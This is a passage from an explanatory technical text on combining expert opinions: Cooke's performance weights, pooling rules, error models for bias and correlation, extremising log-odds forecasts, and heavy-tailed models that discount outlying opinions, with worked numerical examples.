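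Cooke and colleagues also found that the medians of the performance-weighted pools were 58% closer to the truth than an equal-weight average of the experts' medians. But the median of the equal-weight linear pool was 29% closer, so the weights account for a gain of only about 22%. They don't describe holding out questions for this comparison, so some of that gain may be overfitting.

Cooke and colleagues also ran a test that involves no pooling. Opponents of performance weights argue that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure, according to Hanea, McBride and colleagues in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. If the differences were only luck, shuffling the answers among a panel's members should produce panels much like the real one. Cooke and colleagues shuffled each panel 1,000 times. The real panel's average calibration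 score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones in 20 of the 49 studies, where luck would give two or three. They estimate that treating the differences as real in every study would be a mistake in about ten. This is good evidence that some experts are better than others, but it doesn't show whether ten questions are enough to identify them.

Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, used a different measure, a proper scoring rule for the three stated figures, which rewards honest reports. In simulations with eight experts and 20 calibration questions, performance weights without an optimised cut-off scored 14% to 19% better than equal weights on new questions. Optimised weights ranged from 6% better to 1% worse, because they put nearly all the weight on one or two experts. Some of the simulated experts were biased or overconfident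 by design, so there were differences between experts that a method based on records could detect. Such differences also seem to matter when the experts are language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) finds that equal averaging is competitive when all the models are strong, and that Cooke's weights have a clearer advantage once the panel includes noisy ones.

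### Arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means

Cooke's weights go into a linear pool. Cooke compared this pool and an equal-weight linear pool with harmonic pooling on 33 of the studies. Harmonic pooling, which amounts to averaging the experts' 5% points, their medians and so on, had the best combined score in only four studies. Its distributions were much narrower than those of the equal-weight linear pool, and much less accurate. Its calibration score was below 0.05 in 18 studies and below 0.001 in nine of them.

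Cooke's comparison has no figures for the geometric mean, but its results for harmonic pooling, which averages the experts' quantiles, are a reason for caution. If the experts' distributions are normal with equal widths, the geometric mean gives the same result as averaging their quantiles. If the widths differ, it gives an even narrower distribution. Both rules therefore produce a distribution that is too narrow when overconfident experts disagree.

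### Few questions, unstable weights

With only ten questions, dropping one of the overconfident expert's three low misses from the worked example raises the calibration score from 0.014 to 0.063, above a cut-off of 0.05. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, acknowledges that removing a single question can change an expert's score by a factor of three or more.

Optimising the cut-off makes this worse. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, Cooke and colleagues tried all 560 ways of choosing 13 questions to set the weights. Eight experts received weight in at least one of them, and for seven of those eight the weight ranged from 0 to 1. They conclude that cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights, which is a serious limitation for someone who has to defend one study's answer.

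The calibration score also treats the questions as independent. If several cover the same thing in different regions, one surprise can put many true answers in the wrong bins and give a good expert a low score. In a study of political violence, Calleo estimates that 21 questions carried as much information as about 11 independent ones. All 15 experts who answered every question had calibration scores below 0.001, and the optimised weights gave 98% to one of them. Calleo then recalculated 45 published studies, with 453 experts, counting every ten questions as eight. In 29% of the studies, more than 5% of the weight moved between experts. Correcting for dependence did not improve the simulated forecasts, because the uncorrected score is too harsh on everyone but still harshest on the worst experts.

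Early attempts at cross-validation gave conflicting answers. In 2009, Lin and Cheng found no significant difference between performance weights and equal weights. Cooke objects that many of the scores in their 2008 paper don't match the published ones, and that a 2011 analysis by Flandoli and colleagues optimised the weights incorrectly. Correcting the optimisation lowered the score of Cooke's performance weights in a study of Vesuvius. Flandoli and colleagues had found them slightly ahead of equal weights, by 0.377 to 0.365, but with code that others had checked against the standard software, equal weights were ahead by 0.380 to 0.231.

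Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the method works beyond the calibration questions and whether it gives experts a reason to answer each one honestly. Suppose all ten true answers fall inside an expert's 90% ranges, five on each side of the medians. The calibration score is 0.55, but it would have been 0.68 if the expert had deliberately given one range that was certain to miss. Cooke's defence is a theorem that, given a cut-off, honest reports earn the highest expected score in the long run, but ten questions are too few to rely on that. Cooke (2008) called performance beyond the calibration questions the most important issue Clemen had raised, and replied that analysts routinely remove the questions and the experts one at a time and recompute the pool.

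de Nooy did this for 49 studies and found, surprisingly, that equal weights were the least stable on average. The measure explains much of this. It ranks the pool's calibration scores before and after each removal, so a tiny change can count as much as a large one. Removing a question cannot alter an equal-weight pool's answer at all, only its score. And when optimised weights rest on one or two experts, removing anybody else changes nothing, while removing one of those two may change everything.

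### Learning weights for a logarithmic pool

When the same experts forecast repeatedly, the person pooling their forecasts can adjust the weights after every outcome. Neyman and Roughgarden do this for the logarithmic pool in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*. They score forecasts by logarithmic loss, which is −ln of the probability given to what happened.

With this combination, a confidently wrong expert can cause a very large loss. Suppose an event happens after one expert gave it 0.1% and another gave it 50%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 25%, a loss of 1.4, and the logarithmic pool gives 3%, a loss of 3.5. If the first expert had said one in a million, the linear pool's loss would be the same, but the logarithmic pool's would be 6.9. In general, the logarithmic pool's loss is roughly the wrong expert's weight times that expert's own loss, and it has no upper limit.

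For this reason, no algorithm can offer a guarantee for arbitrary experts. An expert with at least half the weight in the first round may give almost no probability to what happens. If the other expert is perfect from then on, the algorithm never makes up the loss. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume that every expert is calibrated. For a yes-or-no event, a calibrated expert gives 1% or less to what actually happens at most 2% of the time, so such large losses are rare. The experts' forecasts can otherwise be related in any way.

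The algorithm starts with equal weights and fixes the weights for each round before seeing the forecasts. Otherwise it could choose weights that reproduce some other rule, such as the linear pool. After the outcome, it works out gᵢ, the rate at which more weight on expert i would have raised the loss. The new weights satisfy

(new wᵢ)^(α−1) = (old wᵢ)^(α−1) + η gᵢ + c

where α is a constant between 0 and ½, η is a small step size, and c makes the weights sum to one. Because the exponent is negative, experts who made the loss worse lose weight.

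Regret here is the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best fixed weights, chosen with hindsight. Over T rounds, the expected regret grows no faster than √T × ln T, so the average regret per forecast shrinks towards zero, though perhaps very slowly. Going by the constants in the proof, with two experts forecasting yes-or-no events, it would take about 100 billion rounds for the guarantee to put the average regret below 0.1. The algorithm may do far better in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

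The calibration condition is the larger obstacle. The guarantee still holds if experts understate probabilities by at most a constant factor, but an expert who gives 0% to something that happens exceeds any such limit. Only 133 of the 516 experts in Cooke and colleagues' studies had calibration scores above 0.05. If forecasters lack a long record, their weights can come from the data of a single Bayesian analysis or from how recent each forecast is, as on the forecasting site Metaculus.

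## How can biased and uncertain opinions be modelled with error terms?

Weighting changes how much an expert counts, but it doesn't correct the expert's errors. A surveyor whose estimates are always £10,000 too low would do badly on Cooke's calibration questions and could lose all influence on the pool, even though adding £10,000 to each estimate would make it accurate. Hartley and French (2020), in *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement*, raise this objection to Cooke's classical model and prefer to correct the bias and keep the expert.

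A supra-Bayesian decision maker, who treats the experts' statements as data, can do this with Bayes' theorem. For an unknown quantity θ,

posterior for θ ∝ prior for θ × probability of the experts' statements if θ is true

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The second factor is a likelihood, like the 60% and 10% for the pump's pressure test, except that it describes people. It has to cover how far and in which direction each expert tends to miss, and how often they miss together. Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi (2020), in *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models*, treat experts as "faulty or uncalibrated measurement devices". A thermometer that always reads two degrees high is as useful as an accurate one to somebody who knows about the two degrees. Hartley and French regard writing down the likelihood as the main difficulty of the method, and as part of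 the reason why analysts have used it less than pooling rules. An error model is the simplest way to write one.

### Truth plus bias plus error

The additive error model says that expert i's estimate is

xᵢ = θ + bᵢ + eᵢ

where bᵢ is the expert's bias and eᵢ is a random error. Suppose that the errors are independent and follow bell curves with mean zero and variances σᵢ², that the decision maker knows the biases and variances, and that their own prior is vague. The likelihood of θ is then a product of bell curves, and its logarithm is, apart from a constant,

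−½ Σ (xᵢ − bᵢ − θ)²/σᵢ²

This is highest where its slope is zero, which means where Σ (xᵢ − bᵢ − θ)/σᵢ² = 0. Solving for θ gives the pooled estimate:

Σ [(xᵢ − bᵢ)/σᵢ²] / Σ [1/σᵢ²]

The decision maker subtracts each expert's bias and then takes a weighted mean, with weights proportional to 1/σᵢ², where σᵢ² is the variance of expert i's error. The variance of the result is 1 / Σ (1/σᵢ²). A decision maker with a definite prior can include the prior's mean as one more opinion, weighted in the same way.

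Suppose surveyor A puts the cost of a repair at £90,000 and surveyor B puts it at £120,000. A's estimates are typically £10,000 too low, with a random error of £5,000 (one standard deviation). B has no bias but a random error of £10,000. A's corrected estimate is £100,000, and A gets four times B's weight, so the pooled estimate is £104,000 with a standard deviation of about £4,500.

Nobody knows a bias exactly, so the corrected estimate xᵢ − bᵢ contains both the expert's random error and the error in the correction. If these errors are independent, their variances add, and the expert's total variance is σᵢ² + τᵢ², where τᵢ² is the variance of the decision maker's uncertainty about bᵢ. If A's bias is estimated at £10,000 with a standard deviation of £12,000, A's total standard deviation rises from £5,000 to £13,000. B then gets 63% of the weight, and the pooled estimate rises to about £112,600.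 A precise expert whose bias is poorly known can therefore deserve less weight than a less precise one.

### A bias the whole panel shares

Averaging reduces independent errors but does nothing to a bias that all the experts have in common. Write each estimate as θ + c + eᵢ, where c is the shared bias, with variance s², and each eᵢ has variance σ². The mean of n estimates is θ + c plus the mean of the errors, so its variance is

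s² + σ²/n

With an individual variance of 1 and a shared-bias variance of 0.5:

| Number of experts | Variance if we ignore the shared bias | Actual variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

Adding more experts cannot bring the variance below 0.5. A decision maker who overlooks the shared bias will also be overconfident. With ten experts, a range meant to contain the truth 95% of the time would do so only about 58% of the time.

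In this example, the ten experts are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, and an infinite panel would be equivalent to only three. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, shows that in general m dependent experts are equivalent to k independent ones, where k is at most m. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, find that the value of additional sources can fall rapidly with dependence. It therefore helps to look for experts whose errors have different causes. Adding ninety more experts with the same shared bias lowers the variance from 0.6 to 0.51, but adding one expert without that bias, whose independent error has variance 1, lowers it to 0.375.

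### Correlated errors and negative weights

A shared bias makes the experts' errors correlated. The statistician Robert Winkler's model, in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, allows for such dependence between sources and becomes reasonably tractable when the errors follow bell curves. The weights then come from the covariance matrix, the table of the experts' error variances and of how each pair of errors varies together. Each expert's weight is proportional to the sum of their row in the inverse of that matrix. For two experts with standard deviations σ_A and σ_B and a correlation of ρ, B's weight is

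(σ_A² − ρσ_Aσ_B) / (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

and A gets the rest. Suppose A says 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and B says 13 with a standard deviation of 2:

| Correlation of errors | B's weight | Pooled estimate | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 9.0 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | −0.57 | 8.3 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 | −0.75 | 7.8 | 0.57 |

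B's weight becomes negative once the correlation exceeds σ_A/σ_B, here 0.5. It follows from the assumptions that the pooled estimate then lies below both opinions. At a correlation of 0.9, whenever A's estimate is 1 too high, B's is 1.8 too high on average. B's estimate is well above A's, so both are probably too high.

The answer now depends heavily on a correlation that nobody knows precisely. Raising the correlation from 0.8 to 0.95 changes the estimate from 9.0 to 7.8 and cuts the standard deviation by more than a third. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016), which discusses the same formula for physics measurements, warns that an inaccurate correlation in this region can lead to understated uncertainty. Physicists measuring the strength of the strong nuclear force ran into this problem in *Studies of event shape observables with the OPAL detector at LEP*. A negative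 weight can cancel a systematic error completely, but they judged that they didn't know their covariance matrix well enough to rely on this.

Forecasters usually estimate the correlation from past errors, which makes the weights unstable. If two equally accurate experts have errors with a correlation of 0.9, the right weight for each is 0.5. An estimate from 20 past outcomes has a standard error of about 0.5, so a weight of 0 or 1 would be unsurprising. The two experts seldom disagree by much, so estimating the weights adds only about 6% to the variance of the pooled error. With ten experts and 20 outcomes, it adds about 90%. *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts* identifies this instability as an important reason why weights based on accuracy and dependence tend to do poorly in practice. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) likewise find that where negative weights are best in theory,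 a small error in the inputs can change the forecast significantly. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) recommends keeping the weights between 0 and 1, which introduces a small bias but greatly reduces the variance. This seems sensible for most panels. The correlation should still widen the pooled distribution, even if it doesn't change the weights.

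### Errors that multiply

For quantities such as costs, where experts tend to be wrong by a multiple, we can treat an estimate as the truth times a bias factor Bᵢ times a random factor. In logarithms,

ln xᵢ = ln θ + ln Bᵢ + eᵢ

This is the additive error model again, so the same derivation applies. The decision maker divides each estimate by its bias factor and takes a weighted geometric mean, with weights proportional to 1/σᵢ², where σᵢ is now the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm. Martz and Bryson (1984) derived this estimator in *A Statistical Model for Combining Biased Expert Opinions* for reliability engineers, who often have to estimate a component's failure rate from little test data.

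Suppose three experts estimate a quantity at 100, 200 and 1,600. The third habitually overestimates fourfold, and the standard deviation of that expert's log error is twice that of the others. Dividing 1,600 by four gives 400. The weights are in the ratio 1 to 1 to ¼, or 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, and the pooled estimate is

100^(4/9) × 200^(4/9) × 400^(1/9) ≈ 159

| Method | Pooled estimate |
| --- | --- |
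| Arithmetic mean | 633 |
| Plain geometric mean | 317 |
| Geometric mean with the unequal weights only | 185 |
| Geometric mean with the bias correction only | 200 |
| Both corrections | 159 |

If the first two experts' log errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% range for the pooled estimate is about 83 to 305, which excludes the plain geometric mean.

Martz and Bryson compared the mean squared errors of the two estimators. Under their model, the plain geometric mean has the larger error unless the estimates are unbiased and equally uncertain. They also noticed that the estimator itself is too high on average, even if its logarithm is right on average, because converting back from logarithms stretches upward errors more than downward ones. If the logarithm has variance v, the estimate is too high by a factor of e^(v/2) on average. In the example v is 1/9, and correcting for this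 lowers the estimate from 159 to 150. The corrected version had a smaller mean squared error in their example problem.

### Putting the errors in log-odds

For the probability of a yes-or-no event, errors are modelled on the log-odds scale. Correcting for an additive bias b would mean subtracting b from the average of the experts' log-odds. A positive b therefore lowers every forecast, whether it is 30% or 70%. This helps with a panel that habitually overrates the chance of wars, for example, but not with one whose forecasts are too close to 50%.

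Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, let the bias shrink opinions instead of shifting them. Let L be the log-odds that the experts' information would justify if somebody could use all of it. Each expert reports

log-oddsᵢ = L/a + eᵢ

with bell-shaped errors of equal variance, where a is a number, usually above one, that measures how timid the experts are. The likelihood is highest when L/a equals the average of the reported log-odds, so

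pooled log-odds = a × average log-odds

This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, then raising it to the power a. Multiplying the log-odds by a number above one pushes the probability away from 50%, which is called extremising. If three experts all say 70%, the geometric mean of their odds is 2.33. With a = 2, the pooled odds are 5.44, a probability of 84%.

The formula has only one parameter, which makes overfitting less likely, and it beat several widely used rules on forecasts of geopolitical events. *Aggregating forecasts* points out that the formula did so even though Satopää and colleagues had shown that the real data violated their assumptions about the distribution of forecasts. Its success is therefore weak evidence for the model behind it.

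Extremising also magnifies outliers. On the panel of five experts, a = 2 lowers the result from 3.5% to 0.13%. The model assumes bell-shaped errors, which don't account for a gross blunder.

### Two reasons to extremise

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why averages of probabilities tend to be too close to 50%. One cause is random error near the ends of the scale, as in the earlier example where a correct probability of 1% became 4.4%. Averaging the log-odds avoids this bias, and so does taking the median of a large panel.

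The other cause is that sensible forecasters allow for what they don't know. Someone whose few facts all point one way may still say only 60%, because facts they haven't seen might point the other way. If everyone on the panel does this but each has seen different facts, the panel has good reason to be more confident than any of its members. Baron and colleagues describe each forecaster as a Bayesian who starts from log-odds of zero and sees noisy evidence. If the prior and the noise are both normally distributed, the forecaster multiplies the log-odds that the evidence suggests by a constant c < 1. Extremising with a = 1/c undoes this shrinkage. The shrinkage affects the mean, the median and the average of log-odds, so it explains why even medians improve with extremising.

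Baron and colleagues then looked for the best value of a on 80 yes-or-no questions about international events, using forecasts from nearly 2,000 people:

| Forecasters, by their own rating on each question | Best a for the mean probability | Best a for the median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More expert | 2.43 | 1.78 |
| Less expert | 3.08 | 2.34 |

The pattern fits the theory. The median needs less extremising because random error doesn't distort it, and self-rated experts' forecasts need less because those experts think they are missing less information. The exact values are less certain. The published margins, 0.03 to 0.09, are the standard deviations of the fitted value when Baron and colleagues left out one question at a time. With 80 questions, the usual formula multiplies these by about nine to get standard errors, so the 2.43 could easily be wrong by 0.4 or more.

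The fitted value of a can also reflect several causes that the data cannot separate. Baron and colleagues concede that forecasters who did not shrink their opinions at all would produce a similar effect if their information happened to be biased against the actual outcomes. They also mention later cases in which the best a was below one, presumably because the forecasters were overconfident. Satopää et al. later separated bias, partial information and noise in *The BIN Model of Forecasting*. A forecaster can correct each one differently, by subtracting bias, extremising to make up for partial information and averaging out noise.

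### How far to extremise

How far the pooled probability should move beyond the experts' average depends on how much their evidence overlaps, which can't be inferred from their reports alone. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), illustrates this with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Someone who sees one flip land heads should give the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. If two experts both report 2/3, the pooled probability should be 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 3/4 if they saw different flips.

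Without a record of past forecasts, one can choose the factor that protects best against the worst case. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, do this for estimates of a quantity when the decision maker knows the prior expectation, the value that everyone would have given before seeing any evidence. Their pooled estimate is

prior + d × (average estimate − prior)

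For k experts they recommend

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1)

The extremising factor d is 1.29 for two experts and 1.53 for five, and it approaches √3, about 1.73, as the panel grows. In the paper's example, economic growth has averaged 3% a year and three models forecast 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%, which average 1.33%. Multiplying the distance between this average and 3% by d, which is about 1.42 for three experts, gives an extremised forecast of 0.64%.

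The result depends on a condition that Neyman and Roughgarden call projective substitutes. Roughly, an expert's information must be less useful when the decision maker already has other experts' information. The condition rules out cases where information is useful only in combination. For example, if two experts each see a random digit, 0 or 1, and the event happens when the digits differ, both will say 50%, and no formula can improve on that. Under the condition, Neyman and Roughgarden measure the share of the possible reduction in squared error, relative to using the prior alone, that a rule is guaranteed to achieve. For five experts, extremising guarantees 41% and plain averaging 34%. Both guarantees shrink towards zero as the panel grows.

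The factor is a compromise. In one example, the best d is 1 if the experts' evidence is identical and k if it is independent. A forecaster who knows anything about how much the evidence overlaps should use that knowledge instead.

The factor of 1.73 also applies to averages of estimates, not to averages of log-odds. The theorem covers averages of probabilities, because a probability is an estimate of an outcome that counts as 0 or 1, but there the formula can give impossible answers. With a prior of 50%, an average of 80% and a large panel, it gives 102%, which the forecaster would have to cut to 100%. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.73 gives a more reasonable 92%, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover that method. The essay *Extremizing with the logistic model* notes that a log-odds error model gives about the same factor if experts shrink their log-odds to 58% of the justified value,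 but it doesn't show that they shrink them by that much.

### Away from what?

Multiplying log-odds by a pushes forecasts away from 50%, which is appropriate only if the experts started from 50%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a place where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have evidence that rain is more probable than usual, so the pooled forecast should rise above 30%. With a factor of 1.73 in log-odds, extremising from 50% lowers it to 19%, while extremising from 20% raises it to 39%.

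Peker and Wilkening (2024), in *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs*, describe the same danger when forecasters share a biased starting point. If they all begin at 70% and their private evidence lowers the average to 60%, extremising from 50% pushes the forecast back up, against the evidence. The remedy is to put the starting log-odds, L₀, into the formula:

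pooled log-odds = L₀ + a × (average log-odds − L₀)

This is the geometric mean of the odds when a = 1, and the earlier rule for independent evidence when a equals the number of experts. Choosing a value in between means guessing how much of the experts' evidence is shared. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) also argues that any pooling rule should include the starting probability, and finds that the best rule usually, but not always, extremises the average forecast, even when the experts share no information.

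### Estimating biases from past assessments

The obvious source of numbers for all of these corrections is past assessments whose true values are now known. If an expert's n past errors average 12 and have a standard deviation of σ, the estimated bias is 12, and the variance of that estimate, σ²/n, is the τ² of the additive model.

When an expert has few past cases, it is better to use the other experts' records too when estimating that expert's bias. Suppose surveyor C's only two past estimates were £12,000 too high on average, and C's random errors have a standard deviation of £10,000. The average of two such errors has a variance of 50, in units of (£1,000)². If surveyors' biases vary around zero with a standard deviation of £5,000, a variance of 25, then the best estimate of C's bias is only 25/(25 + 50) of £12,000, or £4,000. Models like this are called hierarchical because each expert's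 bias comes from a distribution that describes the whole group, and both the biases and the distribution are estimated from the data.

Perälä and colleagues build a hierarchical model in which the experts' bias can change with the true value. They use it to estimate a fish stock's present biomass as a fraction of its biomass before any fishing. In an earlier experiment, six fisheries experts had assessed stocks whose status was known, using the limited data typical of poorly studied fisheries. The experts tended to overestimate low values and underestimate high ones, and the more experienced experts were better calibrated. Subtracting a constant from every estimate would therefore improve the estimates for depleted stocks but worsen those for healthy ones.

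Each expert gives a distribution for the stock's status, and the analyst takes from it a central estimate and a measure of how sure the expert is. The analyst then uses the past cases to fit a curve for each expert that shows the expert's typical estimate for every possible true value. The prior for these curves is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves. The curves also depend on the experts' backgrounds, so one expert's past estimates help to fit the curves of similar experts. For a new stock, the analyst uses the curves to calculate how probable the experts' actual estimates would be under each possible true value, then applies Bayes' theorem.

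Suppose, for simplicity, that an expert's typical estimate is 0.2 + 0.5 × the true value. A stock at 10% of its original size then gets an estimate of 25%, and one at 80% gets 60%. Inverting the formula corrects this bias, so an estimate of 60% indicates a true value of 80%. The correction extremises estimates by doubling their distance from 40%, the value the expert gets right on average. It also doubles the expert's random errors. The less the estimates vary with the truth, the more the correction magnifies these errors, so an expert whose estimates hardly vary provides little information even after correction.

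In the fisheries case, the corrected assessments gave better inferences than the uncorrected ones or a vague uniform guess, and the curves showed important differences in reliability between the experts. However, the model multiplies the experts' likelihoods together, which treats their remaining errors on any one stock as independent. The six experts worked from the same data on each stock, so misleading data would bias them all in the same direction and could make the combined result too confident.

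For yes-or-no events, the record has a different form, because the truth is only ever "yes" or "no". *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) develops an approach by French (1981) and Lindley (1982), in which an expert's stated log-odds follow one bell curve when the event is going to happen and another when it isn't. Suppose an expert's log-odds have averaged 1.5 before events that happened and −0.5 before events that didn't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. When this expert reports log-odds of x, Bayes' theorem adds

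(1.5 − (−0.5)) / 1² × (x − 0.5) = 2(x − 0.5)

to the decision maker's log-odds. The expert is biased upwards, so a report of 50% (x = 0) is evidence against the event, and it lowers a decision maker's 50% to 27%. The factor of 2 corrects for timidity. The model's parameters therefore measure both kinds of bias, as well as accuracy and the dependence between experts.

Past assessments can also be used to correct an expert's stated uncertainty. Hartley and French describe a method by Clemen and Lichtendahl that multiplies the distances from an expert's median to the two outer figures by factors estimated from past cases. The overconfident expert in the section on track records gave 40, 50 and 60 as the 5%, 50% and 95% points, and the range contained only five of ten true answers. If the errors follow a bell curve, the range should be about 2.4 times as wide, giving 26, 50 and 74. Cooke's method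 with a cut-off gave this expert no weight, whereas widening the range keeps any useful information in the medians. Hartley and French acknowledge that experts may feel less accountable for figures that somebody else has altered, but add that leaving known errors in place may mean wilfully ignoring useful information.

When an expert has no track record, other experts' records can be used instead. In *Data-Informed Calibration and Aggregation of Expert Judgment in a Bayesian Framework*, Shirazi (2009) collected experts' relative errors from many fields and built a generic likelihood from them, meant to improve estimates in any discipline. This is a reasonable starting point, but it assumes that the new expert errs like the average expert in the collection.

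### What one round of opinions cannot show

Without such data, several terms in these models cannot be estimated, however large the panel is. The clearest case is shared bias. In the earlier example of the faulty report, the five estimates averaged 112 when the true value was 100. A true value of 112 with no shared bias would fit these estimates just as well as a true value of 100 with a shared bias of 12, because the estimates depend only on the sum of the two. The experts' spread implies a standard error of 1.7 for their mean, so a decision maker who ignored shared bias would think a true value of 100 practically impossible.

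One round isn't enough to estimate each expert's own bias or error variance either. An estimate far above the others could reflect a habit of overestimating or a chance error, and we need the expert's other estimates to tell which. If we fit a separate variance for each expert by maximum likelihood, the likelihood becomes infinite when the pooled estimate equals one expert's opinion and that expert's variance is zero, so the best fit is to trust one arbitrary expert completely. The analyst has to assume equal variances or supply a prior for them. Correlations are even harder to estimate, since the covariance matrix for ten experts contains 55 separate numbers and one round supplies only ten estimates.

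The rest is a matter of judgement, which the model at least makes explicit. A decision maker who thinks the panel might share a bias of about 10 in either direction can set s to 10. The pooled estimate stays at 112, but its standard deviation rises from 1.7 to about 10, and a value of 100 becomes quite plausible.

Asking each expert one more question can recover some of the missing information. Peker and Wilkening ask forecasters for their own probability and their guess at the average of everybody else's. Forecasters with private evidence should expect the others, on average, to be closer to the common starting point. Suppose people who say 50% expect the others to average 62%, and people who say 80% expect them to average 74%. On a straight line through those answers, someone who says 70% expects the others to average 70% too. The common starting point is therefore 70%, and whoever pools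 the forecasts can extremise away from it. In tests on general knowledge, sports and the prices of artworks, this generally improved calibration compared with other methods that need no past data. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) uses the same pair of questions to remove the bias that shared information causes in estimates of quantities. Both methods rely on experts having a fair idea of what their colleagues know, and neither can detect a mistake that every expert makes.

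## How can a model discount an outlying opinion by itself?

In the additive error model, the decision maker sets each expert's bias and error variance before seeing the new opinions. If a usually accurate expert then misplaces a decimal point, the mistake enters the pool with that expert's full weight. Huber weights and trimming add a rule that downweights or removes opinions far from the rest. A Bayesian model can discount the mistake without such a rule, but only if it does not assume that errors are normally distributed.

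### Why normal errors always compromise

Suppose two experts estimate a quantity at 0 and 10, and the decision maker assumes their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The pooled estimate is 5, with a standard deviation of 0.71. If 5 is right, both experts missed by five standard deviations. Under the model's assumptions, the chance of an expert missing by that much is less than one in a million.

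Under the model, 5 is still the most probable value because the logarithm of a bell curve falls with the square of the distance from its center. If the truth is 0, one expert has made an error of 10, which lowers the log-likelihood by 50. If the truth is 5, both experts have made an error of 5, which lowers it by 12.5 each, or 25 in total. So 5 is about 70 billion (e²⁵) times as probable as either expert's answer. However far apart the experts are, an even split of the error is more probable than one expert making all of it. The pooled standard deviation stays at 0.71 even if the second expert says 1,000.

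O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review fifty years of work on conflicts between sources of information. They consider a compromise between the sources unrealistic when it contradicts them.

### De Finetti's argument

*Robustness to outliers in location-scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015) credits the statistician Bruno de Finetti with the first description of how a Bayesian analysis can resolve a conflict between an outlying opinion and the rest. In his argument, each source has its own unknown error variance. An opinion far from the others is evidence that its source has a large variance, and a source with a large variance should get little weight.

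Suppose 90% of opinions are careful, with a standard deviation of 1, and 10% are careless, with a standard deviation of 10. Weights in the additive model are proportional to 1/σ², which is 1 for a careful opinion and 0.01 for a careless one. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an opinion was careful, and hence the expected value of 1/σ², for each distance from the truth:

| Distance from the truth | Probability that the opinion was careful | Expected 1/σ² |
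| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98% | 0.98 |
| 3 | 51% | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.04% | 0.01 |

We don't know the truth, of course, but the model makes this calculation for every possible value of it.

With only two kinds of opinion, the weight can't fall below 0.01, so the pull of a very distant opinion (its weight times its distance) starts to grow again. Full rejection requires a model in which the variance has no upper limit. The usual choice is to let λ = 1/σ² follow a gamma distribution with an average of 1 and a density proportional to

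λ^(v/2 − 1) × e^(−vλ/2)

The number v is called the degrees of freedom. The variances differ widely when v is small, but when v is large they are all close to 1 and the errors are nearly normal.

Let r be an opinion's standardised distance from the truth, which is the distance divided by a scale s that the decision maker has set for that expert. Given λ, the probability density of an error of that size is proportional to √λ × e^(−λr²/2). Multiplying the two expressions gives

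λ^((v+1)/2 − 1) × e^(−λ(v + r²)/2)

This is another gamma distribution, and its average is

(v + 1) / (v + r²)

That average is the opinion's weight. If we add up the same product over all values of λ, we get the probability of the error when the variance is unknown, which is proportional to

(1 + r²/v)^(−(v+1)/2)

This is Student's t distribution with v degrees of freedom, the best-known heavy-tailed distribution. Assuming t errors is therefore the same as assuming normal errors with a separate unknown variance for each opinion.

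The pooled estimate is the weighted mean from the additive error model, with each expert's 1/σᵢ² replaced by their weight divided by sᵢ². Each weight depends on that expert's distance from the pooled estimate, which depends on the weights. A forecaster can therefore start from the median, compute the weights, recompute the estimate and repeat until the estimate stops changing. This finds a peak of the posterior, but finding the posterior mean requires numerical integration.

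### How the influence rises and falls

With 5 degrees of freedom, the pull of an opinion changes with distance as follows:

| Distance r | Pull, normal errors | Pull, Huber | Weight, t errors | Pull, t errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.24 | 2.24 | 1.345 | 0.60 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.345 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.345 | 0.057 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.345 | 0.0006 | 0.06 |

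The pull under t errors is r(v + 1)/(v + r²), which peaks at r = √v. The peak is nearly as high as Huber's maximum, but the pull then falls towards zero, while Huber's stays level.

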